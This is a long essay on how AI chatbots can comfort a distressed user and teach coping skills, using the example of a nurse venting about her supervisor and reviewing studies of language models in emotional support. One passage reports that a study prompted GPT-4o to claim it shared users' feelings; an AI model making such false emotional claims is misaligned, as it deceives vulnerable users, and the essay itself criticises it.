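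Being humiliated at work is highly personal, so these results favour asking the nurse which kind of help is wanted. They also suggest that a chatbot that asks, is told "not tonight" and explains the two columns anyway would do worse than one that never asked.

In *Understanding #vent Channels on Discord*, Oladeji, Wang and colleagues (2024) found a similar problem among people helping one another. They interviewed 13 users and moderators of vent channels, where people on the chat platform Discord share their frustrations. When one woman posted about being ill, people asked whether she had taken any medication. Unrequested advice could make people feel unheard, and one moderator said his channel became less draining after new rules that, among other things, discouraged such advice. Oladeji and colleagues suggest that people who post should say what kind of response they want.

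One of their examples is a person who wants no advice but does want "to know if I'm reasonable or not". That is neither being heard nor being helped in the usual sense, and it may be just what the nurse wants at one in the morning. If she were offered only those two choices, she would have to pick "heard" and might get sympathy when she wanted an honest opinion.

Some people can't say which kind of help they want because they don't know. For someone who is exhausted and ashamed, being asked may be one more thing to deal with. Others would like advice but feel foolish asking for it, so they find it easier to accept a specific offer than to answer an open question.

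Culture may also affect whether someone says they want to be "helped" or "heard". *Did you really need to ask?* describes research suggesting that in more interdependent cultures, support tends to focus on the problem, and asking for emotional support can seem disruptive to the group. In more independent cultures, help with the problem can undermine people's sense that they can manage. Someone might therefore choose the answer that is less embarrassing to give.

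The question can also sound scripted. If the nurse describes the worst evening of her month and the chatbot's first reply is "Would you like to be heard or helped?", it has offered her options without responding to what she said. The same words would sound worse on the fifth night. A better version would validate first and then ask about her situation: "That was a horrible way to end a shift. Do you want to stay with what happened, or think about tomorrow?" If she says she doesn't know, the chatbot can keep listening and leave the question for later. If she has already asked how to face him, it doesn't need to ask.

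### A month of the same supervisor

If a chatbot asks well what kind of help a user wants and always gets the same answer, should it keep doing as she asks? Suppose the nurse writes about her supervisor every night for a month. Each time, the chatbot offers to help her think about what to do, and she says no, she just needs to get it out. Then she thanks it and goes to sleep.

There is a good case for yes. She is an adult who knows the ward, and the chatbot has only what she types late at night. She may already have spoken to the union or be applying for other jobs during the day, and want one place where she doesn't have to be practical. Perhaps she keeps writing about the supervisor because he humiliates somebody every week. If she can't change him and can't afford to leave, comfort is the right response even under the matching model.

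Overriding her would also have drawbacks. The permission experiments suggest she would think less of the advice and be less likely to use it. She might conclude that the nightly question was never sincere and stop confiding in the chatbot. And a designer could easily say that any lesson, even a useless one, is for the user's own good.

The opposing argument is that she made a separate choice on each of thirty nights and never chose the month as a whole. Wanting to vent and go to sleep is reasonable on any one night, but she might not choose a month of such nights if someone described it to her in advance. People put off dentist appointments in the same way, with a decent reason each day.

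The nurse's satisfaction is weak evidence that the arrangement is working, because people who talk about an upsetting event tend to overestimate how much talking has helped. One of the Discord users Oladeji and colleagues interviewed thought that vent channels could foster helplessness, with people posting about the same difficulty repeatedly, receiving sympathy and changing nothing. This is one frustrated helper's impression, but many good friends would have said something by the third week, and the nurse might later wonder why the chatbot hadn't.

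The two arguments conflict less than they seem to, because she has only refused advice about her supervisor, at one in the morning, just after a shift. Nobody has asked her whether she is content with how the month has gone, or whether she would like to learn something to use the next time a scene keeps replaying in her mind. The chatbot can respect all thirty refusals and still ask her these questions once, at a better time.

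If the AI remembers earlier chats, it might wait to offer an exercise until she opens it on a Saturday afternoon for help with a recipe. It could then write, "You've written about your supervisor most nights this month, and you've wanted to get it out, not fix it. We can keep doing that. There's also an exercise for scenes that keep replaying. It takes about ten minutes to learn, and you'd need to try it a few times without me. Would you like to learn it on a day off?"

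If she said yes to that message, she would really be consenting to be taught. She would know why the subject had come up and how much work it involved, and she would be deciding when she wasn't upset. She would also know that the comfort would continue if she refused. Otherwise her yes would mean little, since she might agree only to keep her listener. If she says "sure, go on then" at one in the morning, she is agreeing only to hear a tip.

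Her consent would cover that exercise, not a nightly course. Suppose she agrees on Saturday and asks the chatbot to remind her after the next bad shift. On Tuesday it does, and she writes, "not tonight". The chatbot should accept that, because she loses very little by skipping the exercise once and she asked for only a single reminder. One could argue that Saturday's request deserves more weight because she was calmer then, but if the chatbot pressed her, it would again be giving advice she had declined. If she wrote instead that she was thinking of harming herself, it should suggest urgent help whether or not she had asked for any.

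She may also say no on Saturday, perhaps because she has a transfer coming through in June and wants only company until then. If she does say no, the chatbot should drop the subject and return to it only if something changes or she brings it up.

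## What language models do when people seek comfort

Few real chatbots would wait until the nurse's day off to offer her a lesson. In 2024, researchers found that language models acting as therapists often responded to distress by offering solutions. Newer models nearly always comfort the person first, but they usually do several other things in the same message and rarely just listen.

### Models that went straight to solutions

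*A Computational Framework for Behavioral Assessment of LLM Therapists* (Chiu, Sharma and colleagues, 2024) presents BOLT, a system for measuring how language models behave when users ask them to act as therapists. The researchers tested GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and two sizes of Llama 2. The models wrote single replies within real therapy transcripts and also held whole conversations with simulated clients. Another language model then labelled what each reply did, using 13 categories such as reflecting an emotion, asking about an experience and solving a problem.

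Chiu and colleagues compared the models with human therapists in 259 motivational interviewing sessions that earlier researchers had marked as high or low in quality. Therapists in the high-quality sessions reflected emotions more, asked more questions and turned to problem-solving less often. All four models turned to problem-solving more often than even the therapists in the low-quality sessions. GPT-4 did so 32 percentage points more often than the average human therapist and 27 points more often than those in the low-quality sessions.

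The gap also appeared just after clients shared a negative emotion, when GPT-4 exceeded the human average by 18 points. Three of the four models started planning with clients about two or three turns earlier than therapists did. A nurse who told GPT-4 that she couldn't stop replaying the handover might well have received a kind sentence followed by a plan for the next day's meeting.

All the models reflected clients' emotions slightly more often than the average therapist, and GPT-4 told clients far more often that their reactions were normal. Linehan's scale counts this as validation, but in the human sessions it was more common in low-quality therapy. Perhaps saying "that's normal" often ends a discussion the client wanted to continue. BOLT recorded which behaviours occurred and when, but not how skilfully the therapist used them, so it can't show whether this is the reason. Its labelling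 was also only moderately accurate.

When Chiu and colleagues instructed GPT-4, the best model, to do less problem-solving, the share of its replies that contained any fell from 48% to 27%, so it was able to do less than it did by default. The same instruction barely changed GPT-3.5's share, which went from 40% to 39%.

In *A Comparison of Responses from Human Therapists and Large Language Model–Based Chatbots*, Scholich, Barr and colleagues (2025) had seventeen licensed therapists and seven chatbots reply to the same messages from two fictional people. One was caught between his girlfriend and his parents. The other described depression and social anxiety, and later suicidal thoughts. The researchers counted how often various behaviors appeared in each therapist's or chatbot's replies.

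| What the replies did | Therapists (average count) | Chatbots (average count) |
|---|---|---|
| Asked the person to say more | 6.6 | 3.4 |
| Made a suggestion | 3.0 | 7.4 |
| Explained something about psychology or therapy | 2.4 | 3.7 |
| Affirmed something the person did or said | 0.8 | 2.3 |
| Reassured | 0.2 | 1.6 |
| Named the person's feelings | 1.4 | 1.4 |

The chatbots also wrote more than three times as many words. When the therapists read some of the chatbots' replies, they praised the validation and disliked the advice. One said ChatGPT's suggestion to do relaxing activities was "just so generic" and felt dismissive. Another said a step-by-step plan left out what the person might have learned for "situations down the road". That therapist wanted something close to skill teaching and thought the advice had hindered it.

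The comparison probably exaggerates the difference a little. The messages were scripted, so a therapist who asked a good question never got an answer, and people typing into a survey tend to be brief. The chatbots were also the versions available in May 2024, which are now several generations old.

### Newer models comfort almost everyone

Chi and colleagues ran the largest study of a recent model, with a scoring guide that separates comforting people from changing how they interpret their situation. They took 2,991 Reddit posts, about half from forums for venting and half from forums for advice. They left out any post containing words such as "venting" or "advice", so that the model had to infer what the person wanted from the content.

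GPT-5.6 answered each post three times, once with no special instruction, once as a close friend of the writer and once as a licensed therapist. Two other models, Qwen3.8-Max and Claude Sonnet 5, then scored the replies. Chi and colleagues analysed the 8,930 replies that both models had scored.

Comfort behaviours (validation, calming and esteem support) each appeared in 80% to 93% of replies, and reframing behaviours (reappraisal, psychoeducation and gentle pushback) each appeared in 68% to 85%. A third group, which Chi and colleagues call endorsement, was less common, at 19% to 40%. Endorsement mostly means agreeing with the user's explanation of events or judgement of other people, which goes further than validating a feeling.

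GPT-5.6 would therefore probably tell the nurse that her humiliation makes sense and, in the same message, offer another way to see her supervisor. It's hard to say whether that is a fault. Reframing worked in Nils and Rimé's film experiment, but it had no detectable benefit for Nozaki and Mikolajczak's forum users when they were unusually upset. Someone writing at one in the morning is likely to be unusually upset too.

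The model adjusted its replies to what people seemed to want. Replies to venting posts scored 0.58 standard deviations higher on comfort than replies to advice-seeking posts, and 0.31 higher on endorsement. The two kinds of post came mostly from different people, so something other than the wish to vent may explain part of these differences. But the difference in endorsement remained after Chi and colleagues adjusted for length, topic and negative feeling.

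GPT-5.6's scores also depended on the role it played. The table shows how many standard deviations each role moved them from its scores with no instruction. The last column shows how helpful ordinary people found a sample of the replies.

| Role | Comfort | Reframing | Endorsement | Helpfulness (0–4) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No instruction | – | – | – | 2.73 |
| Friend | +0.35 | −0.08 | +0.21 | 2.87 |
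| Therapist | +0.48 | +0.22 | −0.10 | 2.78 |

In the role of therapist, the model both comforted and reframed more. This supports the idea that the two aims needn't compete, at least in the wording of a reply. The model comforted slightly more as a therapist than as a friend, but that difference disappeared once Chi and colleagues adjusted for reply length. The difference in reframing remained.

The helpfulness ratings came from 94 US adults, who each read one post and its three replies without knowing that a model had written them. They rated the friend and the therapist about equally helpful. They also missed 12 of the 30 endorsements that two clinically trained annotators had both identified. A company that chose between the two roles by helpfulness ratings would have little reason to prefer either, even though the friend would be more likely to agree with the nurse that her supervisor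 wants her gone.

These raters judged replies to other people's problems, and might have noticed more if the problems had been their own. Endorsement is also hard to judge, as the two trained annotators agreed much less about it than about comfort.

Because the guide has no category for advice, the study can't show whether models still tend to try to solve people's problems. *I Don't Need Solution. I Need Emotional Support* (Son, Lim and colleagues, 2026) suggests that they do. Its preliminary study found that existing models tended to offer repetitive solutions without enough regard for the person's emotional needs. The two findings are compatible because a reply can validate the nurse in its first sentence and then give her six tips.

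Son and colleagues then trained a model, EVA, to observe and reflect a person's situation before offering support and guidance. They first trained it on empathic conversation in general. To teach it this order, they then used conversations labelled with levels of emotional validation as they progressed. EVA did significantly better than the alternatives in both automatic and human evaluations, and its replies were less formulaic.

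One of the automatic measures, EVAEval, checks whether a reply follows the same theory of validation that guided the training. A high score mainly shows that the training worked as intended. The human evaluations are better evidence that people would prefer the resulting replies, though ratings of a comforting message usually exaggerate how much it helps.

### The same comfort for everyone

People tend to rate comfort from language models as more empathic than comfort from other people. In *AI generates well-liked but templatic empathic responses*, Gueorguieva, Zhan and colleagues propose that models have learned a template that people like. They sorted the language of empathic replies into ten tactics, such as validating feelings and paraphrasing, and found that models consistently use a well-liked set of them.

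Template replies can also be too intense. *Too Polite to be Human* (Park, Kim and Kim, 2025), a study of Korean conversations, found that most models over-empathised, using stronger expressions than people did. *EmoHarbor* (Ye, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 advanced models on 100 user profiles and found that they wrote empathic replies but consistently failed to tailor their support to the individual.

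Suppose the chatbot writes, "That sounds incredibly painful, and your feelings are completely valid." The reply isn't wrong, and it may be just what the nurse wants to read on the first night. But it is so general that it would also fit a death or a lost suitcase, and by the tenth night she will probably skip to what comes next.

A template also lets a model respond without learning more about the person. In *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist*, Zeng, Emami and Choi (2026) found that two small open models showed empathy by default but not an exploratory stance, in which a clinician tries to learn more before responding. This is a mild criticism, because the psychologist they consulted considered exploration desirable only in moderation. A directive stance didn't score as a default either, which fits poorly with the earlier findings about advice. Both results came from single replies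 scored by a language model.

### Knowing when to write very little

Counsellors sometimes answer a long, painful message with just "mm" or "that sounds hard". These replies contain almost no information, but they show that the counsellor is listening and let the client continue. Qi (2026) tested whether language models use such replies in *When Less Is More*.

Qi selected several hundred moments from Chinese and Japanese text counselling in which a human counsellor had replied this briefly, and asked GPT-5.4 to write the counsellor's next message. The model never wrote a brief one. In Chinese, its replies averaged 132 characters, compared with about five for the human counsellors. When Qi then told it to favour a brief reply while the client was still expressing emotions or experiences, it replied briefly in 97% of the Chinese cases and 82% of the Japanese ones.

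The model can write a short acknowledgement but doesn't do so without an instruction. The high figures don't show that the instruction helped it judge when to be brief, because a counsellor had been brief at every one of these moments, and a program that always answered "mm" would have scored 100%. To test that judgement, Qi would also have needed moments when the client had finished and wanted a proper answer.

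Brief replies are also a small part of counselling by text. Qi found that they made up 4% to 5% of counsellors' turns in the two collections of text conversations, compared with 21% in transcripts of face-to-face sessions. Qi warns that too many of them may seem mechanical or irritating. A user who gets a reply of a word or two to a long message might also reasonably think the app isn't working.

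But if she writes only "he did it in front of everyone" and is clearly about to say more, a long, sensitive reply would make her read about her feelings before she has finished describing what happened.

*I Understand How You Feel* (2026) says that models tend to over-validate, by doing it too early, too often or without enough evidence that the person needs it. It separates three abilities: recognising a validating reply, detecting when to validate, and writing the reply. Current models are good at writing validating replies, but detecting the right moment is harder, and the paper introduces a system called MEGUMI to do this more accurately.

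There is much evidence against early advice, but validation can also come too early. Suppose the nurse mentions that her supervisor brought up a late medication at handover, and asks how the ward should record it. A chatbot that answers "that must have been so humiliating" attributes to her a feeling she hasn't expressed.

### Comfort that people resented

When OpenAI updated ChatGPT's most-used model in March 2026, it acknowledged that the previous version, GPT-5.2 Instant, could come across as overbearing or make unwarranted assumptions about what users intended or felt. According to OpenAI's *GPT‑5.3 Instant* (2026), the new version would cut back on phrases such as "Stop. Take a breath."

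Taking a slow breath can be good advice, but telling a user to stop and breathe when they have asked an ordinary question implies that they are panicking. People also resist being ordered to feel a certain way.

OpenAI illustrated the change with a user who asked why they couldn't find love in San Francisco. GPT-5.2 Instant began, "First of all — you're not broken, and it's not just you." The user hadn't suggested that they were broken. Reassuring someone about a worry they don't have is worse than not reassuring them, because it can give them the worry.

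GPT-5.3 Instant's reply still opens with reassurance that many people struggle with dating there and that it's not usually because something is wrong with them, although OpenAI says the model goes straight into the answer. The wording is calmer and no longer sounds like a response to a crisis. Both versions then give a long list of explanations before asking about the user's own experience. OpenAI published this one example and no measurement of how often either version made such assumptions, so the size of the improvement is unknown.

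*Incongruent Positivity* (Almajed and ALdayel, 2026) describes the same kind of failure more generally. It sorts well-meant but misplaced positive replies into three types. Dismissive replies treat the person as overreacting, minimising replies shrink the problem with generic advice, and unrealistic replies promise too much. The paper's example of a dismissive reply, to a student overwhelmed by homework, is "Stop overthinking, try taking a deep breath and move on."

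Annotators compared the top-ranked human reply to each of 745 Reddit posts with a reply from a language model. About half the posts came from forums on grief and stress, and the rest from forums on relationships and general advice. The model's replies were more often dismissive or minimising than the human ones, especially in the grief and stress forums, where such replies would hurt most.

This comparison is unfair to current chatbots because it compared Llama 3.2 1B, a model small enough to run on a phone, with the human reply that forum users had liked best. The result doesn't show how often a leading model would dismiss somebody's grief. The categories are still useful because they identify attempts at comfort that might seem kind on a quick read but aren't.

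Their example of minimising starts with "Everyone goes through this" and then recommends drinking more water. That opening plays down what happened to the nurse, though it resembles the fifth level of Linehan's validation scale, which treats the person's reaction as normal. A reply at that level would be "Most people would feel humiliated if a boss did that in front of the team", because it presents her feeling as fitting what happened. The difference may help to explain why Chiu and colleagues found so much normalising in poor therapy.

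### People who are hard to help

Most simulated users in tests of emotional support are easy to comfort. They describe the problem clearly, answer questions and feel better within a few turns. In *When Seekers Are Hard to Help*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when simulated users are harder to comfort.

Eight experienced counsellors acted out difficult clients in conversations with Chinese support systems. Some of these clients gave one-word answers, and others rejected every suggestion or avoided the real problem. In interviews afterwards, the counsellors said that many systems offered a little empathy and then advice, without exploring what the person felt or how the problem had started. They also complained of repeated validation, stock phrases and too much agreement, so the same system could validate too much and still give advice too soon.

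Yang and colleagues used these sessions to build a simulated client who resists help. They ran 17 systems through 50 cases, each with a cooperative client and a difficult one, and had another language model score the conversations from 1 to 5. Nearly all the systems did much worse with difficult clients. GPT-5.4 had the best results overall, but its scores for keeping the client engaged and improving their mood fell from nearly 5 to 1.82 and 1.52. Small models built for emotional support usually did worse than large general-purpose ones.

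The low mood scores are partly due to the design, because at every turn the simulator had a 30% chance of making the client feel worse, whatever the system had written. Even an excellent counsellor would have struggled to cheer up such a client within the 20-turn limit. The comparison between systems is more informative, since the same 30% chance applied to all of them.

In one conversation, GPT-5.4 began with an exploratory question, but the client rejected it and asked for concrete help. GPT-5.4 acknowledged the mismatch and gave specific guidance on talking to the client's mother. When the client said the suggested wording would never persuade the mother, GPT-5.4 stopped adding suggestions and changed the goal from persuading her to setting boundaries with her. EmoLLM, a specialised model, kept recommending communication, patience and relaxation after the client had said these were impractical.

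GPT-5.4's client wanted advice but was getting questions, so more listening would have been the wrong correction. The model helped by identifying its mistake and changing its approach.

*Stress-Testing Emotional Support Models* (2026), from another group, found a similar weakness using more varied simulated users trained on real Reddit conversations. Seven well-known support models did worse with these users, in ways that earlier tests had hidden.

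### Where the habits come from

Training data is the cause with the best evidence. Qi searched seven collections of counselling dialogues for brief acknowledgements. They were common in the three collections that came from people and almost absent from the four written by language models. One of those four had only three in 491,304 counsellor turns. Such a collection contains almost no examples of a counsellor simply listening for a model to learn from.

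The clearest test was in Japanese. A general model, Llama 3.1 Swallow, wrote a brief reply at only 3% of the moments where a counsellor had done so. After Qi trained the same model on conversations by human counsellors, the figure rose to 83%. In Chinese, the figure was only 13% for a different model trained on human conversations, and less than 1% for two models trained on synthetic ones.

Training on difficult clients also changes how well a model adapts its strategy to the client. Yang and colleagues trained one copy of a small model on 1,000 conversations with cooperative simulated clients and another on 1,000 with difficult ones. The original model scored 1.28 out of 5 for adapting its strategy, the copy trained on cooperative clients scored 2.14, and the copy trained on difficult clients scored 2.50.

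These experiments show that training data can create or reduce the habit in small models, but they don't show why GPT-5.4, which learned from far more than counselling transcripts, wrote long replies whenever Qi let it choose.

Chiu and colleagues suggested that people's ratings are the likely reason models offer solutions. Companies commonly train models with reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare replies and the training pushes the model towards the ones they prefer. If raters judge each reply by how helpful it is, they may well favour one that contains a solution. This explanation is plausible, but Chiu and colleagues didn't compare a model before and after such training.

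The evidence about automated raters is better. Qi had two language models score replies using a guide from earlier research that rewards comprehensiveness and professionalism, among other things. GPT-5.4's long replies in Chinese scored 2.23 out of 2.25. When it switched to brief replies, its score fell to 0.41, and the human counsellors' replies scored 0.46. The raters saw all the replies to a message side by side, which probably made the short ones look worse. Still, training a model on these scores would favour long replies and discourage listening.

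Human raters may have different tastes. People in Chi and colleagues' study found replies about equally helpful however much reframing they contained, and Gueorguieva and colleagues' work suggests that people like the standard empathic template. Human preferences may therefore explain the warm opening of a typical reply better than the advice that follows it.

A third possible cause is testing models one reply at a time. A rater who sees a single reply can't tell that the nurse has read the same validation on four previous nights, or that she has already refused the advice. Ye and colleagues argue that current evaluations tend to reward generic empathy. But a poor test can cause a habit only if developers use it to choose or train their models; otherwise it just fails to detect the habit. None of these studies compared models trained on single replies with models trained on whole conversations.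 Yang and colleagues' results don't provide that comparison either, because their cooperative and difficult clients both held long conversations, and the difference came from the kind of client.

OpenAI's experience suggests that tests can miss what users dislike. The company changed GPT-5.2 Instant's tone in response to user feedback, and it says problems with tone and conversational flow "don't always show up in benchmarks".

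## Ways to teach a coping skill without dismissing the feeling

A designer can have the chatbot teach the nurse a skill in at least five ways. It can comfort her first and teach afterwards, do both in one message, ask before teaching, choose a skill that doesn't involve disputing her view, or leave the lesson for another day. Good helpers combine these methods, but each has its own evidence and can fail in its own way.

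### Comfort, then questions, then the lesson

*When Should Advice Be Given?* (Feng, 2014) describes a model in which the helper first comforts the person, then asks about the problem and helps to analyse it, and only then gives advice. Comfort eases the distress and makes the rest of the conversation feel safer. The questions keep the helper from recommending something the person has already tried or can't do.

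Feng first tested the model in 2009 with European Americans. The results mostly supported it, but asking about the problem didn't make the advice more effective. The 2014 experiment repeated the test with 572 students in the United States and 540 in China. Each student read a conversation with a friend about a failed exam or an underpaid part-time job and imagined being in it. The friend's advice was always of the same quality, but it came before, after or without the comfort and the questions, in eleven arrangements.

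| Where the advice came | Quality of advice (1–7) | Intention to follow it (1–7) |
|---|---|---|
| After comfort | 5.74 | 5.31 |
| Before comfort | 5.49 | 4.93 |
| Without comfort | 5.15 | 4.81 |
| After questions | 5.76 | 5.28 |
| Before questions | 5.15 | 4.96 |
| Without questions | 5.21 | 4.82 |

This comparison, which the research on resistance lacked, kept the advice the same and changed only its place in the conversation. Advice did best after comfort, and this time the questions helped too. When the friend did both before advising, comforting before asking questions scored higher than the reverse order, by 5.68 to 5.14 for quality and 6.11 to 5.64 for intention.

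The full three-step order isn't clearly the best, though. It scored slightly lower for quality than the average for all the arrangements that put comfort before advice, but students were much more willing to act on it.

The students were also reading a script in which the person had already said they didn't know what to do. Feng suspects that preparation matters more when nobody has asked for advice, as in the nurse's case. In *Sense or sensibility?*, the order hardly mattered, perhaps because both kinds of help came in a single imagined reply.

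Evidence from real conversations also favours good comforting. In *The influence of emotional support quality on advice evaluation*, Severen, Branch and colleagues studied 228 people who had each discussed a current problem with a friend. The quality of the friend's comforting affected how polite and sound the advice seemed, which in turn affected how well it worked.

The psychologist Clara Hill developed a similar scheme for counsellors. The helper explores the problem with the person (exploration), helps them understand themselves better (insight), and then helps them decide what to do (action). *Towards Emotional Support Dialog Systems* (2021) adapted this scheme for ESConv, a collection of support conversations that many AI researchers now use to train and test models. The paper's framework replaces insight with comforting, and is meant to cover help from friends and family as well as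 professionals.

*Before and After ChatGPT* (2026) describes ESConv's usual order as exploration, comforting and action, which includes offering practical information or suggestions. This order supports the nurse much as a kind friend would, but it has no stage in which she works something out for herself, so a model trained on ESConv has no such stage to imitate when teaching her a skill.

Sequences tend to fail when a chatbot follows them rigidly. *ESC-Judge* (2025) includes an instruction for a model to move "systematically" through Hill's three stages. If the nurse opened with "how do I walk in there tomorrow?", a chatbot following that instruction too strictly would make her talk about her feelings before it answered. In Hill's own scheme, the helper can change the order to suit the person.

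*DeepPsy-Agent* (Chen and Sun, 2025) describes a system that can also move back from action to insight if the user resists a suggestion such as talking to a supervisor. Chen and Sun report an "action adoption rate" of 68.9%, against 15% to 36% for three other models, but they don't explain how they measured it, so the figure is less useful than the idea of stepping back.

The hard part is noticing when the person isn't ready to learn a skill. *Affective Flow Language Model for Emotional Support Conversation* (2026) describes someone who fears freezing under pressure in a technical round. In its second turn, one model suggests ways to practise. The other first acknowledges the effect of earlier failures, and proposes two low-pressure steps only once the obstacle is specific. Practising was reasonable advice, but it didn't respond to the fear of freezing. A plan for tomorrow's meeting might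 likewise fail to respond to what the nurse who just stood there was feeling.

### Comfort and a new view in one message

The nurse might close the app before a chatbot reached its third step. The chatbot could instead name the feeling, accept it as legitimate and offer another view of the event in the same reply. In Nils and Rimé's film experiment, friends offered both empathy and reframing in one short conversation.

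Li and Shih, in *Managing Anger*, tested blending with 1,208 working adults in the United States. Each described a recent work incident that had made them angry, then exchanged at least five rounds of messages with GPT-4o. In all four groups, the model tried to change how the person saw the incident, for instance by suggesting a difficult colleague might have personal problems. In two of the groups, it also validated the person's emotion in each reply. Some people knew they were talking to an AI, while others believed they were talking to a human expert.

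| Partner's label | Replies | Fall in anger (1–7 scale) | Perceived success (1–7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | Reappraisal only | 0.92 | 3.44 |
| AI | Reappraisal with validation | 1.18 | 3.82 |
| Human | Reappraisal only | 1.24 | 4.03 |
| Human | Reappraisal with validation | 1.49 | 4.30 |

When people knew they were talking to an AI, adding validation made reappraisal work better on both measures. The gains were small, about a fifth of a standard deviation, but they brought the AI roughly level with a supposedly human partner who offered reappraisal without validation. Validation didn't significantly change how much people's overall negative feelings fell or how much they wanted to continue the conversation.

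Li and Shih found no sign that warmth makes an AI teacher seem less credible. People thought the validating AI was more expert and no less objective.

They also felt more attached to it, and in the statistical model attachment accounted for about 77% of the gain in perceived success. The researchers tested each explanation separately, so the shares overlap and add up to more than 100%. The role of attachment is a difficulty for a designer who hopes the nurse will need the chatbot less over time.

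No group in the experiment received validation alone, so the results can't show whether adding a reappraisal helped more than validation by itself. The researchers measured anger only right after the conversation and didn't test whether participants could handle the next incident better. The model supplied the reappraisals, so participants didn't have to learn to produce their own.

The prompt also had the AI claim to share people's feelings. One sample line was "I can't help but feel a bit hurt as well", and another mentioned times when the AI had felt the same way. A chatbot shouldn't say such things to the nurse, and nobody knows whether the gain would remain if it validated feelings only in truthful ways.

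Messages that blend validation with a skill easily become crowded. If one reply contains sympathy, a theory about the supervisor and an exercise, the nurse will probably respond only to the part that annoyed her.

### Asking, offering and asking again

In Miller and Rollnick's motivational interviewing, counsellors give information using a routine they call ask-offer-ask. The helper asks what the person already knows or has tried, and whether they'd like to hear an idea. If they would, the helper offers one small piece of information without pressing it, then asks what they make of it.

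The chatbot might first ask the nurse, "What do you normally do when something gets stuck in your head like this?" If she says that nothing works, it could ask, "Do you want to hear what some people try?" It would then describe the two columns in a sentence and ask, "Does that sound any use to you, or not really?" A hurried helper is likely to skip this last question, which lets the nurse say that the idea doesn't fit before she tries it and fails.

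The first question may also make the offer unnecessary, because the nurse may think of her own way to cope. An idea of her own doesn't imply that she lacks something. Counsellors at Crisis Text Line learn to prompt people to think of their own ways to cope instead of recommending specific ones. *Balancing Objectives in Counseling Conversations* (Zhang and Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil, 2020) gives the example "Can you think of anything that has helped when you've been stressed before?" *StageWell* (2026), a collection of Chinese support dialogues, includes a separate stage in which the supporter helps the person recall strengths, past successes and ways of coping.

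The evidence for the full routine is mostly indirect. Feng cites several studies in which people's readiness to receive advice affected how they responded to it, and the permission experiments gave some support to waiting for the person to say yes before giving advice on personal matters.

Laban, Wang and Gunes (2025), in *A Robot-Led Intervention for Emotion Regulation*, tried a partly similar approach with 21 students, who each talked with a small humanoid robot five times in two weeks. The robot used GPT-3.5 to name the feelings students had described, and asked whether they were ready for another question. Later it asked about something difficult in their lives and used good things they had mentioned earlier to help them see it differently. Students reported understanding and controlling their emotions better, but the study had no control group, so the improvement may have had other causes.

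Asking permission can also become a formality. "Would it be OK if I shared a quick technique?" is hard to refuse politely, especially when the chatbot has already begun to describe the technique. Questions can be tiresome too. Someone who has lain awake for two hours and is asked what helps may well answer, reasonably, "If I knew what helped, I'd be doing it." The chatbot should then make one specific offer or keep her company.

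### Choosing a skill that doesn't argue with her

Some skills are easier to accept because they don't require the person to give up their account of what happened. The two-column exercise is harder to accept because the nurse eventually has to move "he wants me gone" from the facts column to the conclusions column, which may feel like losing an argument.

*One size does not fit all* (2023) reports two experiments, with 50 and 268 people, that compared validation with three kinds of reframe. Participants shared personal experiences and rated responses to them. Perspective taking means considering other people's points of view ("perhaps he was under pressure"). Positive focus means looking on the bright side ("at least you know what he's like now"). Temporal distancing means paying attention to how things change with time ("how will this look a year from now?").

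Validation was the most comforting response in both experiments, and the one people preferred. In the larger experiment, temporal distancing was the only reframe that people judged no less helpful than validation. One likely reason is that people can use it without changing how they interpret what happened. The nurse can still believe that her supervisor was cruel and wants her gone while thinking that the evening will matter less in a year.

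The question also seems to work when people use it on their own troubles. *Fear From Afar, Not So Risky After All* describes research by Bruehlman-Senecal and Ayduk in which people became less distressed about a recent stressor when they considered how they'd feel about it in the distant future. A sense that feelings don't last helped explain the effect. In *Reliability and Validity of a Temporal Distancing Emotion Regulation Task in Adolescence*, young people imagined moderately distressing situations, and thinking about the distant future eased their distress more than thinking about the near future. Asking how someone will feel in a year is therefore probably better than asking how they'll feel next week.

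This makes temporal distancing a good first skill. It can be explained in one sentence, requires no writing, and can be used during a handover. But the nurse has to look ahead herself. If the chatbot tells her "you won't even remember this in a year", it is only reassuring her, and she may feel that it has dismissed the worst evening of her month.

Asking how a problem will look in a year can also be the wrong question. If a supervisor humiliates someone every week, the problem looks worse over a year than over one night. After a death, life a year from now may be what the person dreads.

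A gentle suggestion may still not address the person's problem. *ESC-Skills* (Zhu, Dou and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a chatbot that suggests listing pros and cons to someone whose real trouble is self-doubt and fear of failure, and the person keeps ruminating. To prevent such mistakes, the paper's system gives a model a bank of 34 documented "skills", with notes on when to use each one and what to avoid. These skills are for the chatbot, so a user might benefit from them without learning any themselves.

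*One size does not fit all* also found that people who had themselves offered reframes to someone else benefited most from receiving them. To help decide whether to offer a reframe, a chatbot could ask the nurse what she'd say to a colleague in her position. If she says "I'd just give her a hug", she may not want a new perspective, but if she says "I'd tell her he'll have forgotten by Friday", she has already started to reframe the situation.

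### Leaving the lesson for another day

In dialectical behaviour therapy, clients learn skills in classes, usually weekly and in groups, that are separate from individual therapy. Between sessions, clients can phone their therapist for brief coaching on how to use a skill in a crisis. The therapist doesn't have to teach anything new on the phone, because the client has already practised the skill on a calmer day.

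A timetable also makes a lesson less insulting, because a class that learns to tolerate distress this week is following a schedule, not responding to how one client behaved at work. A chatbot could imitate this by teaching the nurse the two columns on a Saturday afternoon, with an old quarrel about a parking space as the example. After the next bad shift, it would only need to ask, "Would the columns help tonight, or do you just want to talk?"

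The studies of skills training mentioned earlier suggest that separate classes can help people, but they didn't test the timetable. The timetable has two risks. The nurse may never open the app on a Saturday, since people who feel fine have little reason to practise. And a skill she learned calmly at her kitchen table may not come to mind when she is ashamed and exhausted, which is why the coaching matters.

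Another way to separate the roles is to give them to different speakers. *From Dyads to Groups* (2026) describes a group chat in which one AI agent gives advice and teaching while a second gives only empathy and encouragement. The comforting agent then never has to switch from comfort to teaching. But the nurse could easily become fond of one agent and ignore the other, and two agents replying to a single message at one in the morning may be too many.

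### When to turn from the feeling to the future

Every method except postponing the skill entirely requires the chatbot to judge when the nurse has talked enough about what happened. Crisis counsellors often face this problem. If they move on too quickly, people feel rushed, but if they stay on the story too long, people may go over it repeatedly without making progress.

Zhang and Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil had access to more than 1.5 million text conversations from Crisis Text Line, and found a way to measure whether a counsellor's message moves the conversation forwards or looks back at what the person has said. They reason that a message that moves the conversation forwards allows only a narrow range of replies. For example, asking whether someone has confided in anyone mostly produces answers about friends and sisters. A message that looks back fits only a narrow range of earlier messages.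 "That sounds frustrating" follows accounts of frustrating things, but almost anything can come after it.

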